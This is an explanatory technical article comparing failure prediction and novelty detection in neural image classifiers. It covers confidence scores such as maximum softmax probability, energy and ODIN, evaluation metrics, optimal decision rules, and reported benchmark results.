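# Failure prediction and novelty detection as tests of whether an internal representation can be trusted

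## What are failure prediction and novelty detection?

Failure prediction and novelty detection are two ways of deciding whether to rely on the output of a neural network, a program that learns a task from examples. In failure prediction, a monitor scores the network's answers on familiar kinds of input, and wrong answers should get lower scores than right ones. In novelty detection, a monitor separates inputs that resemble the training data from inputs that do not. Engineers want both so that a medical or driving system can hand a doubtful case to a person instead of acting on it. The two are separate tasks, and a method that improves one often worsens the other.

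### From picture to confidence score

An image classifier trained on photographs of cats, dogs and horses receives each photograph as a grid of pixel values. Successive layers transform the grid, and the last layer before the output produces a list of numbers, called features, that summarise what the network has extracted from the picture. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) describes this pipeline for ViT-B/16, a common vision network with 768 features.

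A final linear layer turns the features $\phi(x)$ of a picture $x$ into one raw score per class, called a logit: $z = W\phi(x) + b$. Logits can take any value. The softmax function converts them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a clear photograph of a cat produces logits of 5 for cat, 2 for dog and 0 for horse. The exponentials are roughly 148, 7.4 and 1, so cat receives a probability of about 0.95 and dog receives most of the rest. The classifier outputs the class with the highest probability, here "cat".

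A confidence score is any number computed from the network to decide whether to accept its answer. The simplest is the top probability, 0.95 in the example, called the maximum softmax probability (MSP). The engineer picks a threshold, say 0.7, and the system acts on answers that score at or above it and withholds the others. Other confidence scores are computed directly from the logits, or from the distance between the input's features and those of the training images, but the system uses them in the same way.

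Softmax gives probabilities that sum to one over the trained classes, with nothing left for "none of these". A classifier trained on cats, dogs and horses therefore divides all the probability among those three classes, even when the input is a photograph of a teapot. Because the exponential grows quickly, a modest lead in the logits is enough to give one class a probability close to one.

### What each monitor has to separate

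*Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) formally defines both tasks using the same rule, which accepts an input if its score $s(x)$ reaches a threshold $\delta$ and rejects it otherwise. In failure prediction, every test input is familiar, meaning that it comes from the same distribution as the training data, and the monitor should reject exactly those the classifier gets wrong. In novelty detection, the test inputs are a mixture of familiar and novel ones in unknown proportion, and the monitor should reject the novel ones and accept the familiar ones, including those the classifier gets wrong.

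Failure prediction is also called misclassification detection, and machine-learning researchers usually call novelty detection out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. In their survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) use "novelty detection" only for new patterns within a familiar context. The contrast with failure prediction uses the broader sense, which covers any input unlike the training data.

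Four pictures illustrate the contrast. The first is the clear photograph of a cat. The second is also an ordinary photograph, but the cat is half hidden under a blanket and the classifier labels it "dog". The third shows a fox, for which the classifier has no class. The fourth is an ink drawing of a cat, which the classifier labels correctly although it was trained only on photographs. The MSP values are invented.

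| Picture | Answer | MSP | Ideal failure predictor | Ideal novelty detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cat | cat (right) | 0.95 | high score | high score |
| Half-hidden cat | dog (wrong) | 0.61 | low score | high score |
| Fox | dog (wrong) | 0.89 | outside the strict task; low if all errors count | low score |
| Ink drawing of a cat | cat (right) | 0.73 | outside the strict task; high if all answers count | disputed |

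Failure prediction and novelty detection clearly conflict on the half-hidden cat. A novelty detector should give it a high score, but a system that acts on that score will treat the cat as a dog. The fox is less of a problem in principle, because every label the classifier can give it is wrong, so anyone who wants to prevent all errors will also want to reject it. But MSP with a threshold of 0.7 would accept it.

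An input can be novel because the object belongs to no trained class, which is called new-class shift (or semantic shift), or because a trained class looks different from its training examples, which is called appearance shift (or covariate shift). *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes appearance shift as a change in the distribution of inputs, $P(X)$, while the labels stay the same, and new-class shift as a change in the distribution of labels, $P(Y)$, as well. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) gives varied examples of appearance shift, including image corruption, scans from a different hospital and breeds of a known animal that were absent from training.

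Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) argue in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for novelty detectors, that a detector should not flag such inputs, because a blurry dog is still a dog and a good system should recognise it as one. Yang and colleagues mostly agree but allow exceptions, such as a medical classifier whose users want it to refuse anything that departs from its training data. Whether a detector should flag the ink drawing therefore depends on what the user expects the classifier to handle, which one cannot tell from the picture. Jaeger and colleagues use this point to criticise novelty detection as a whole. They argue that, under appearance shift, how much variation makes an outlier is a matter of judgement, whereas the classifier's answer is simply right or wrong.

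Researchers also grade novelty by its distance from the training data. Near novelty closely resembles that data and far novelty does not. For the cat, dog and horse classifier, a fox is near and a photographed house number is far. In the original benchmark, *OpenOOD* (2022), near sets differ from the training data only in their classes, while far sets also have an obviously different style. This works well enough for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, where the near sets show other everyday objects and the far sets show digits, textures and scenery. ImageNet's 1,000 classes are so varied that Zhang and colleagues could not separate near sets from far ones by meaning. They used the performance of existing detectors instead, so high scores on "far" ImageNet sets partly reflect how the sets were sorted. Jaeger and colleagues object that the word "near" is misleading,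 because an unusual-looking member of a trained class is even nearer, and tests of novelty detectors have generally left such cases out.

### How researchers measure a monitor

Accuracy is a poor measure here because a monitor that accepts every input is right 95% of the time if the classifier errs on 5% of inputs. Researchers therefore mostly measure how well a score ranks cases. The most common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen good case scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one. Good cases are correct answers in failure prediction and familiar inputs in novelty detection. Guessing gives an AUROC of 50%, and a perfect ranking gives 100%.

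Suppose a classifier gives six answers. The four right ones score 0.98, 0.91, 0.74 and 0.62, and the two wrong ones score 0.81 and 0.55. That makes eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Two of the right answers score higher than the error at 0.81, and all four score higher than the error at 0.55, so the AUROC is 6/8, or 75%.

AUROC depends only on how a score ranks the answers, so losing part of that ranking can lower it. Jaeger and colleagues found that large networks often produce top probabilities so close to one that a computer using 32-bit numbers rounds them to exactly one, and the ranking among those answers is lost. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, switching to 64-bit numbers raised the AUROC of MSP for failure prediction from about 86% to 95%, with no change to the network.

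The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) comes closer than AUROC to showing how often a system will act on a wrong answer. It is the average of the error rates among the highest-scoring answer, the top two, the top three and so on, up to the full set. For the six answers above, the error rates are 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and 1/3, which average to about 0.19. Lower is better, but even a perfect ranking would score about 0.09 here, because the full set still includes the two wrong answers. *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (2018) introduced "excess AURC", the difference between the actual and ideal values, which is about 0.10 in this example.

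Researchers disagree about which version to prefer. Plain AURC improves when the classifier makes fewer errors, even if the monitor is no better. Jaeger and colleagues consider this an advantage because some monitoring methods change how the classifier is trained. Such a method could cause extra errors that are easy to spot, which would raise its AUROC while making the system worse. Shin and Kim use excess AURC because they want to isolate the ranking. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) rejects AURC for comparing methods across thresholds and proposes a replacement, AUGRC, based on how often the system accepts a wrong answer.

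The false positive rate at 95% true positives describes a single threshold setting. The threshold is set low enough to accept 95% of the good cases, and the rate is the share of bad cases that also get through. Zhu and colleagues report results for MSP on CIFAR-10, with a classifier that is right 94% of the time. MSP's AUROC for failure prediction is 90%, but a threshold that keeps 95% of the right answers also lets through 43% of the wrong ones. Papers differ in which cases they count as positives. Zhang and colleagues count novel inputs as positives, so their figure is the share of familiar inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of the novel ones.

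### Calibration is a separate matter

A classifier is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy on average, so that, for example, 80% of the answers to which it assigns 80% confidence are right. A monitor needs scores that rank right answers above wrong ones, and calibration is neither necessary nor sufficient for that. A classifier that is right 80% of the time and assigns 0.80 to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't be used to pick out the errors. One that assigns 0.52 to every right answer and 0.51 to every wrong one ranks them perfectly, though it is badly calibrated. Adjusting the scores afterwards seldom improves the ranking because, as *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026) explains, a correction that preserves the order of the scores cannot make them better at separating cases.

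Temperature scaling, a popular correction that divides all logits by one constant before the softmax, almost falls under this rule because it approximately preserves the ranking by MSP. Kalita and Singh (2026) write in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* that the ranking is unchanged, but this is guaranteed only with two classes. For example, suppose one answer has probability 0.79, with the rest split equally between two other classes, and another has 0.69, with the rest on a single other class. Halving the logits changes these probabilities to 0.58 and 0.60, which reverses their order. In practice the effect is small. On one CIFAR-10 network, Zhu and colleagues measured an AUROC of 90.8% before scaling, 89.2% with the constant fitted to held-out data, and 90.9% with it fitted to the test data.

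### One baseline, two literatures

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) introduced the two tasks to deep learning together, as related problems, and proposed MSP as the baseline for both. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection". On CIFAR-10, MSP reached an AUROC of 93% for separating right from wrong answers and 95% for separating the familiar test images from photographs of scenes. However, MSP still averaged 80% on wrong CIFAR-10 answers, and 91% when a classifier of handwritten digits was given images of random noise. The probability itself is therefore a poor guide to whether an answer is right, but ranking inputs by it is useful because right answers on familiar inputs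 tend to score higher still.

In one of their experiments, MSP was much better at failure prediction than at novelty detection. They trained a network on newspaper text to label words by part of speech. MSP detected the network's errors on newspaper text with an AUROC of 96%, but it separated newspaper text from tweets at only 80% and from blog posts at 61%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. They attributed the blog result to the similarity between blog and newspaper prose.

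After that the research split. Yang and colleagues recount that work on novelty began by improving scores based on the network's output, then moved to scores that had less to do with confidence in an answer. An early method called ODIN applies a very large temperature and slightly perturbs the input to widen the gap between familiar and novel cases. Yang and colleagues note that its score may no longer be a meaningful measure of predictive confidence. Meanwhile, researchers on failure prediction trained auxiliary networks to estimate whether the classifier was right, or checked its answer against the nearest training examples. In 2022 Jaeger and colleagues described "largely separated research fields", each with its own tests. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, find that most work still treats the tasks separately.

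MSP has outlasted many of the scores meant to replace it, at least for failure prediction, where Shin and Kim still call it the canonical baseline. Kalita and Singh ran 201 evaluations of a rival score based on whether a network's answer stays the same when the image changes slightly. On clean data, this score detected errors less well than MSP in every family of networks they tried.

The difference between the tasks also matters for perceptual reality monitoring (PRM), a theory that a perceptual state is conscious when a monitor marks it as reliably reflecting the world now. Similarly, HOT-2, a proposed indicator of consciousness in AI systems, requires "metacognitive monitoring distinguishing reliable perceptual representations from noise". "Reliable" is ambiguous here. The half-hidden cat puts the classifier into a state that is ordinary for its training but wrong about the world, while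 the ink drawing puts it into a state that is unusual but right. A failure predictor would flag only the first state, and a strict novelty detector only the second, so whether a given AI system has anything like a reality monitor may depend on which kind of monitoring we look for.

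## Why do the two tasks call for different scores?

The two tasks would call for different scores even if an engineer knew exactly how often every input occurs and how likely it is to belong to each class. The best score for failure prediction depends on how clearly an input belongs to one trained class rather than another, while the best score for novelty detection depends on how common the input is among familiar inputs compared with novel ones. The same input can score high on one and low on the other.

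### The best rule for each task

In failure prediction, suppose that a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing, and withholding an answer costs $c$, a number between 0 and 1. Write $P(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the input $x$ belongs to class $y$. A classifier that always picks the most probable class is wrong with probability $1 - \max_y P(y \mid x)$, which is therefore the expected cost of accepting its answer. Accepting costs no more than rejecting when

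$$\max_y P(y \mid x) \ge 1 - c.$$

This is Chow's rule, which *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) traces to a 1970 paper by Chow. MSP is the network's own estimate of the left-hand side.

In novelty detection, let $\pi$ be the share of familiar inputs among everything the system will meet. Let $p(x \mid \text{in})$ be the density of familiar inputs at $x$, meaning how thickly they cluster there, and $p(x \mid \text{out})$ the density of novel ones. The monitor can make two mistakes, rejecting a familiar input or accepting a novel one. If both cost the same, it should accept whenever the input is more likely to be familiar than novel, which works out as

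$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{in})}{p(x \mid \text{out})} > \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}.$$

Zhu and colleagues state both rules in this form. If one kind of mistake is worse than the other, only the threshold on the right-hand side changes. In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) justify the density ratio with the Neyman–Pearson lemma. The lemma implies that, for any given share of familiar inputs wrongly flagged, no other score catches more novel inputs than the density ratio does, so none can have a higher AUROC.

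*Know When to Abstain* (2025) applies the same lemma to failure prediction. The best score is again a ratio of densities, but it compares inputs the classifier gets right with inputs it gets wrong. Up to a constant, that ratio equals the top class probability divided by one minus that probability, so it ranks inputs exactly as Chow's rule does. The overall density of $x$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. The density ratio for novelty does not depend on labels, so relabeling every training image would leave it unchanged.

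### A worked example

Suppose each input is a single number. Two classes are equally likely and normally distributed, with means −2 and 2 and variance 1. Novel inputs are uniformly distributed between −10 and 10, so their density there is 0.05. Half of all inputs are familiar ($\pi = 0.5$), and the loss for rejecting an answer is $c = 0.3$. Chow's rule then accepts when the top class probability is at least 0.7, and the novelty rule accepts when the density ratio is above 1.

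| Input | Top class probability | Chow's rule | Density ratio | Novelty rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x = 0$ | 0.50 | reject | 1.08 | accept |
| $x = 2$ | almost 1 | accept | 3.99 | accept |
| $x = 6$ | almost 1 | accept | 0.001 | reject |

At $x = 0$ the input lies midway between the classes, so the classifier can only guess, but familiar inputs are still slightly denser there than novel ones. At $x = 6$ the input is far from both classes but much closer to the one at 2 than the one at −2, so if it belonged to either class, it would almost certainly be the one at 2. The top class probability is calculated on the assumption that the input belongs to one of the two classes, so it is high at $x = 6$ even if the input belongs to neither.

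Over the whole line, Chow's rule rejects only inputs within about 0.21 of zero, and the novelty rule rejects only those more than about 3.66 from zero, so the two rejected regions do not overlap. Chow's rule catches about 40% of the classifier's errors on familiar inputs but accepts 98% of novel inputs. The novelty rule catches about 63% of novel inputs and practically none of the errors. Moving the thresholds does not remove this difference, because the two scores rank inputs differently. For example, the top class probability ranks $x = 6$ above $x = 0$, and the density ratio ranks it below.

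The scores do partly agree. Both rank $x = 0$ below $x = 2$, because the gap between these two classes is both ambiguous and fairly sparse. If familiar inputs made up 45% of the total instead of 50%, the novelty threshold would rise to 1.22 and the novelty rule would reject $x = 0$ too. Zhu and colleagues draw a similar pair of classes in which the novelty rule does reject inputs in the gap, and they use this agreement to explain why MSP is a reasonable baseline for both tasks. But the agreement depends on the classes being well separated. With means of −1 and 1, familiar inputs would be densest at $x = 0$, so the input that is hardest to classify would also score as the most familiar.

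In tests by Paplhám and colleagues, novelty detection did not reliably pick out the avoidable part of a model's error, the part that more training data would remove. They call this part the regret and define it as the excess of the model's expected loss over that of the best possible predictor. In a one-dimensional problem where they knew every quantity, three scores rejected largely different inputs. The best score for overall error rejected those with noisy outcomes, the best score for regret rejected those where the model's curve was wrong, and the density ratio rejected those where training data were sparse. The researchers also ranked fourteen uncertainty methods on CIFAR-10 test images, each labelled by about fifty people. The ranking by regret had a correlation of only 0.18 with the ranking by near-novelty detection and 0.04 with the ranking by far-novelty detection. On photographs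 of faces labelled by apparent age, the correlations were 0.64 and 0.47, so the mismatch varies considerably with the data.

### One number for both aims

Many engineers simply want to avoid acting on wrong answers, whatever their cause. Suppose that every answer to a novel input counts as an error, an assumption that Li and colleagues build into their joint measure of reliability. An answer can then be right only if the input is familiar and the classifier also picks the right class:

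$$P(\text{right} \mid x) = P(\text{in} \mid x) \times \max_y P(y \mid x, \text{in}).$$

The first factor is the probability that the input is familiar, which Bayes' rule gives from the densities and $\pi$. The second is the top class probability from Chow's rule. In the worked example, the product is about 0.26 at $x = 0$, 0.80 at $x = 2$ and 0.001 at $x = 6$. If rejecting any input incurs a loss of 0.3, the engineer should accept inputs for which the product is at least 0.7, so only $x = 2$ among these three.

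This rule is stricter than applying the two earlier rules one after the other. Both accept $x = 0.6$, where the top class probability is 0.92 and the density ratio is 1.63. But the input has only a 0.62 chance of being familiar, so the chance of a right answer is 0.57.

A single score can therefore serve both aims in principle, if it estimates this product, but it will not be the best score on either test alone. For example, if $x = 4$ and $x = 0.4$ are both familiar inputs, the classifier is almost certainly right about the first and has a one in six chance of being wrong about the second. But the first is more likely to be novel, so its product is lower, at 0.35 against 0.48. A failure-prediction test uses only familiar inputs, so it would penalize this ordering, even though it is correct for a system that will meet both kinds.

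The product rule also depends on a novel input costing no more than an ordinary error. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, derive a more general rule. They give a weight of $c_\text{in}$ to rejecting a familiar input, $c_\text{out}$ to accepting a novel one, and $1 - c_\text{in} - c_\text{out}$ to an ordinary error. The best system rejects when

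$$(1 - c_\text{in} - c_\text{out})\left(1 - \max_y P(y \mid x, \text{in})\right) + c_\text{out}\,\frac{p(x \mid \text{out})}{p(x \mid \text{in})} > c_\text{in}.$$

Setting $c_\text{out}$ to zero reduces the formula to Chow's rule. If the two costs add up to 1, ordinary errors get no weight and the formula reduces to the density-ratio rule. The formula adds the two quantities, whereas the product rule multiplies them, but the two rules can still make the same decisions. They do so in the worked example when $c_\text{in} = 0.15$, $c_\text{out} = 0.35$ and the product rule's threshold is 0.7.

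When the two kinds of error carry different penalties, the product is not enough to decide whether to accept an answer. Suppose an answer has an 80% chance of being right, and the penalties are 1 for an ordinary error, 5 for answering a novel input and 0.3 for rejecting. If the remaining 20% is the risk of confusing two known classes, accepting has an average penalty of 0.2, so the system should accept. If it is the risk that the input is novel, the average penalty is 1.0, so the system should reject. The engineer therefore needs a separate estimate of each risk, which is the theoretical case for systems with two scores.

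Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, derive a sum of the same form from three different statements of the goal. Their example has three overlapping classes and a narrow cluster of novel inputs centred on one of them, so rejecting the cluster also means rejecting many familiar inputs that the classifier would get right. The systems had to accept 70% of familiar inputs and no more than 20% of novel ones. The ideal novelty score had an AUROC of 88%, but the classifier was wrong on 15.7% of the familiar inputs that this score accepted. The ideal error score could not meet the limit on novel inputs. A weighted sum of the two scores lowered the error rate to 13.3%.

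### What novelty scores compute instead

Nobody knows the true densities of photographs, so practical detectors use substitutes. MSP is a poor substitute because softmax removes the information needed to detect new classes. For example, a blurred picture might have a 10% chance of showing a fox and a 30% chance each of showing a cat, a dog or a horse, while a second picture has a 97% chance of showing a fox and a 1% chance of showing each of the others. A classifier trained without foxes should give each known class a probability of one third for both pictures, so MSP cannot separate them. Narasimhan and colleagues prove that, for new classes of this kind, no fixed threshold on MSP is the best rule in general.

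The energy score keeps some of what softmax removes. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, compute it from the logits $z_k$ as

$$-E(x) = \log \sum_k e^{z_k},$$

with high values marking familiar inputs. Logits of 5, 2 and 0 give the same softmax probabilities as logits of 2, −1 and −3, but the energy scores are 5.05 and 2.05. The idea is that familiar inputs produce larger logits overall. In one of their examples, a familiar CIFAR-10 image and a photograph of a house number had MSPs of 1.0 and 0.99, while their energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11.

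Ordinary training does not force energy to follow the density of familiar inputs. Adding the same amount to all the logits for an input changes its energy but not its softmax probabilities, so the usual training loss stays the same. Liu and colleagues argue that energy is aligned with density because training tends to raise the score on familiar inputs, but the link is looser than this suggests.

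The energy score can fail to separate right answers from wrong ones. The logarithm of MSP is the largest logit minus the energy score, so if the largest logit stays the same while another class's logit rises, the energy score rises and MSP falls. A picture with logits of 5, 2 and 0 has an MSP of 0.95 and an energy score of 5.05. If the logits are 5, 5 and 0, the classifier can only guess between two classes, and MSP drops to 0.50, but the energy score rises to 5.70. The ambiguous picture therefore looks more familiar by its energy score. The maximum logit, another common novelty score and a limiting case of energy, is 5 for both pictures, so it cannot distinguish them.

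ODIN has a related weakness, because its very large temperature makes the ranking depend almost entirely on how far the top logit exceeds the average logit. A large gap may indicate that the network has found strong evidence for something, as it tends to with familiar inputs, but it reveals little about how close the second-highest logit is. With ten classes, two logits of 8 and eight of 0 put the top logit 6.4 above the average, while one logit of 5 and nine of 0 put it only 4.5 above. ODIN without its input perturbation would score the first case higher, even though the top two classes are tied there and MSP is 0.94 in the second case.

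Outlier exposure changes the training instead of the score. The engineer adds a large set of unrelated images and trains the network to spread its probability evenly over the $K$ classes whenever it receives one. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, work out what MSP would become in a network that learned this perfectly:

$$P(\text{in} \mid x)\left[\max_y P(y \mid x, \text{in}) - \frac{1}{K}\right] + \frac{1}{K}.$$

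This is close to the product rule, not the density ratio. It gives about 0.50, 0.90 and 0.50 at $x = 0$, 2 and 6 in the worked example, which is sensible for a system meant to avoid all errors. But the first factor shrinks every difference in class confidence, especially for unusual familiar inputs. Outlier exposure lowers the ideal MSP from 1.00 to 0.68 at $x = 4$ and from 0.83 to 0.69 at $x = 0.4$, so a near-certain answer and a doubtful one score almost the same. Zhu and colleagues give this compression as the reason outlier exposure harms failure prediction. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, they observed more overlap between the scores of right and wrong answers with outlier exposure than with ordinary training.

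Two other ways of training on outliers lead to different targets. Bitterwolf and colleagues show that if the engineer trains the energy score to separate familiar images from outliers, the ideal result depends only on $P(\text{in} \mid x)$, not on class confidence. Their proof does not cover energy computed from an ordinary classifier. If the engineer instead adds an extra "none of these" class, the highest probability among the real classes is exactly the product of $P(\text{in} \mid x)$ and class confidence. Even for pure novelty detection, it is not clear that leaving out class confidence is better. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar inputs, the product let through 16.5% of novel inputs on CIFAR-10, against 18.8% for the score based only on the extra class. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, the product let through more, 33.3% against 31.1%. Bitterwolf and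 colleagues suggest that class confidence makes a detector less dependent on the particular outliers used in training.

### What the argument assumes

The optimal rules require known densities, and learning these is the hard part. A labelled training set provides evidence about $P(y \mid x)$ but contains no novel inputs. *SCOD* (Franc, Paplham and Prusa, 2024) proves that no algorithm can be guaranteed to learn the best combined rule from any amount of familiar data alone, unless it assumes something about the distributions. This is a worst-case result, so methods can still work well on natural images, but only by relying on assumptions about what novel images look like.

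A classifier's features may also lack the necessary information. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. A detector based on distance in feature space separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of 54%, barely better than guessing. The network could tell cats from vehicles without the features that distinguish cats from dogs, so training did not favour learning them. The density ratio of the original images might separate cats from dogs very well, but a monitor that receives only the features cannot recover it.

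Computing the ratio also requires choosing a distribution of novel inputs. Using only the density of familiar inputs still makes this choice implicitly, since Bitterwolf and colleagues show that it is equivalent to choosing uniform noise. That is harmless in the worked example, where novel inputs are uniform, but it is a bad choice for photographs because a score that separates cats from random pixels may not separate cats from foxes. Chow's rule doesn't require a distribution of novel inputs because it concerns only familiar ones.

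Finally, the product rule assumes new-class shift, and Zhu and colleagues also restrict their analysis of novelty detection to that case. Under appearance shift the classifier may be right about a novel input, as it was about the ink drawing of a cat. The chance of a right answer then has a second term, the probability that the input is novel times the classifier's accuracy on novel inputs. If the novel inputs at $x = 6$ were unusual members of the trained classes and the classifier labelled 80% of them correctly, the chance of a right answer there would be about 0.80 instead of 0.001. The engineer should then accept the answer, even though the input is almost certainly novel.

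## How much do novelty detectors worsen failure prediction?

On ordinary image classifiers, replacing MSP with a score designed for novelty detection typically lowers the AUROC for failure prediction by 3 to 10 points. On some more recent models the drop is larger, and some novelty scores do little better than chance. In a few tests there is no drop.

### The original experiments

Zhu and colleagues showed the effect in three types of network (ResNet110, WideResNet and DenseNet) trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, averaging each result over three runs. They measured how well six novelty detection methods separated the networks' right answers from their wrong ones on familiar images, and confirmed that the methods did detect novel images.

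Four of the methods are scores computed from an already trained classifier: maximum logit, energy, ODIN and ReAct, which caps unusually large feature values before computing the energy. The other two, outlier exposure and LogitNorm, change how the network is trained and then use MSP as the score. LogitNorm holds the overall size of the logits fixed during training, so the network cannot become more confident by scaling them all up.

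The table gives the AUROC for failure prediction, in per cent. C10 and C100 stand for the two datasets.

| Method | ResNet110, C10 | WideResNet, C10 | DenseNet, C10 | ResNet110, C100 | WideResNet, C100 | DenseNet, C100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, ordinary training | 90.13 | 93.14 | 93.14 | 84.91 | 88.50 | 86.20 |
| Outlier exposure | 90.02 | 93.09 | 91.44 | 83.81 | 86.36 | 84.25 |
| LogitNorm | 88.82 | 91.06 | 88.70 | 79.56 | 82.23 | 78.14 |
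| Maximum logit | 85.00 | 90.60 | 89.57 | 77.73 | 85.62 | 79.14 |
| Energy | 84.72 | 90.47 | 89.21 | 76.80 | 85.05 | 78.03 |
| ReAct | 79.86 | 92.16 | 89.93 | 74.87 | 85.43 | 68.05 |
| ODIN | 79.45 | 74.70 | 82.02 | 68.95 | 81.02 | 75.71 |

MSP with ordinary training predicted failures better than the novelty methods in all 36 comparisons, though some of the margins were tiny. Zhu and colleagues also trained two networks on ImageNet, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, which classified 70% and 76% of the test images correctly. The novelty methods again predicted failures less well than MSP.

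### Scores added after training

The four scores added after training provide the cleaner evidence because they are applied to the same network, with the same answers and errors. Any loss in failure prediction must therefore come from how the score ranks those answers.

ResNet110 classifies 73.3% of CIFAR-100 images correctly. Among pairs of one right and one wrong answer, MSP ranks the wrong one higher in about 15%, energy in 23% and ODIN in 31%. AURC is 8.9% with MSP, 12.9% with energy and 16.8% with ODIN. A random ranking would have an average AURC of 26.7%, the network's overall error rate, and a perfect ranking would have 3.9%. MSP achieves 78% of the possible improvement over a random ranking, and ODIN only 44%.

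How much a score loses depends heavily on the network, so a single figure for the loss would be misleading even for one detector. Maximum logit and energy lose between 2.5 and 8.2 points, with the smallest losses on WideResNet. ReAct varies much more, losing 1 point on WideResNet with CIFAR-10 but 18 on DenseNet with CIFAR-100. ODIN loses at least 7 points in every case.

These losses are also easy to avoid, because they come from using the novelty score to detect both novel inputs and errors. The network has not changed, so an engineer can use a novelty score to detect novel inputs and still use MSP to look for errors.

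### Methods that change the training

Outlier exposure and LogitNorm are harder to judge because they change the network's answers. On CIFAR-10, ResNet110 had an error rate of 5.7% with ordinary training, 6.2% with outlier exposure and 7.4% with LogitNorm. The AUROCs are therefore computed on different sets of errors, and a difference between them may have little to do with the score.

LogitNorm does worse than ordinary training on both AUROC and AURC. Its AUROC is 1.3 to 4.4 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 5.3 to 8.1 points lower on CIFAR-100. For ResNet110 on CIFAR-10, its AURC, which also reflects the additional errors, is 1.26%, compared with 0.95% for ordinary training.

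The evidence that outlier exposure worsens failure prediction is weaker. On CIFAR-10, its AUROC is 0.11 points below the baseline with ResNet110 and 0.05 below with WideResNet. Both gaps are much smaller than the baseline's standard deviations across training runs, which are 0.46 and 0.38. The drop is clearer on CIFAR-100, at 1 to 2 points.

However, AUROC averages over all thresholds, so it can hide a loss at the one an engineer uses. With WideResNet on CIFAR-10, a threshold that keeps 95% of the right answers lets through 30% of the errors after ordinary training and 39% after outlier exposure. Outlier exposure does score slightly better on CIFAR-10 by the area under the precision-recall curve for errors, which summarises how many of the rejected answers are wrong. But that measure tends to rise when errors become more common, as they do here, so it is weak evidence of a better ranking.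 Outlier exposure seems to harm failure prediction a little, but much less than the scores based on logits do.

Training methods such as LogitNorm also lack the easy remedy, because an engineer can't use the ordinary network's MSP without keeping that network as well.

### Better calibration, worse ranking

Zhu and colleagues found that calibration methods can do similar damage to failure prediction. This is more surprising, because calibration concerns the same familiar inputs as failure prediction. Two of these methods, label smoothing and mixup, improved calibration in their experiments. Label smoothing trains the network to give the right class a probability somewhat below 100% and to spread the rest over the other classes. Mixup trains it on blends of two images whose labels are blended in the same proportion.

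On CIFAR-10, label smoothing lowered the AUROC for failure prediction by 9 to 10 points on all three networks, more than most of the novelty methods did. Mixup lowered it by 2 to 4 points. The drops on CIFAR-100 were much smaller, at most 2.5 points for label smoothing and 0.9 for mixup.

Mixup raised ResNet110's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.3% to 94.7% but worsened its AURC from 0.95% to 1.63%. A threshold that kept 95% of the correct answers let through 41% of the errors, down from 43% without Mixup. At least part of the increase in AURC must therefore come from stricter thresholds, where some errors rank among the network's most confident answers. This is bad for a cautious system that acts only on those answers and hands the rest to a person.

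Zhu and colleagues explain the result by using a standard division of a classifier's avoidable loss into two parts. The calibration loss measures how far the stated confidence is from the actual accuracy. The grouping loss measures how much the true chances of being right vary among answers with the same score. If 80% of the answers that score 0.80 are right, they add no calibration loss, but they do add grouping loss if half of them have a 99% chance of being right and the other half have a 61% chance.

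Methods such as label smoothing lower confidence generally, including on easy images that the network classifies correctly. This brings average confidence closer to accuracy but removes information about which images are difficult. Zhu and colleagues observed that label smoothing increased the grouping loss on ResNet110.

The trade-off does not always occur. With ResNet110 on CIFAR-100, focal loss, which concentrates training on difficult examples, reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 15.0% to 5.7%, while AUROC fell by only 0.3 points. With the same network on CIFAR-10, AUROC rose by 0.5 points.

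### Medical images

*Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) compared nine confidence scores on six medical imaging datasets, which ranged from microscope images of kidney cells to chest X-rays and photographs of the retina. None of the alternatives consistently beat the softmax probability of the predicted class, so a method's success at calibration or novelty detection was no reason to expect better failure prediction. This is a weaker result than finding that the alternatives generally do harm.

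Most of the nine methods measure uncertainty in general, so the benchmark does not directly test scores like energy. One such method is an ensemble, which averages the outputs of several separately trained networks. The closest to a pure novelty detector is DUQ, which measures an input's distance from the centre of each class in feature space. DUQ required its own training, and the resulting classifier labelled only 56% of breast ultrasound scans correctly, compared with 74% for the ordinary network. A poor result for DUQ's confidence score would therefore be hard to interpret.

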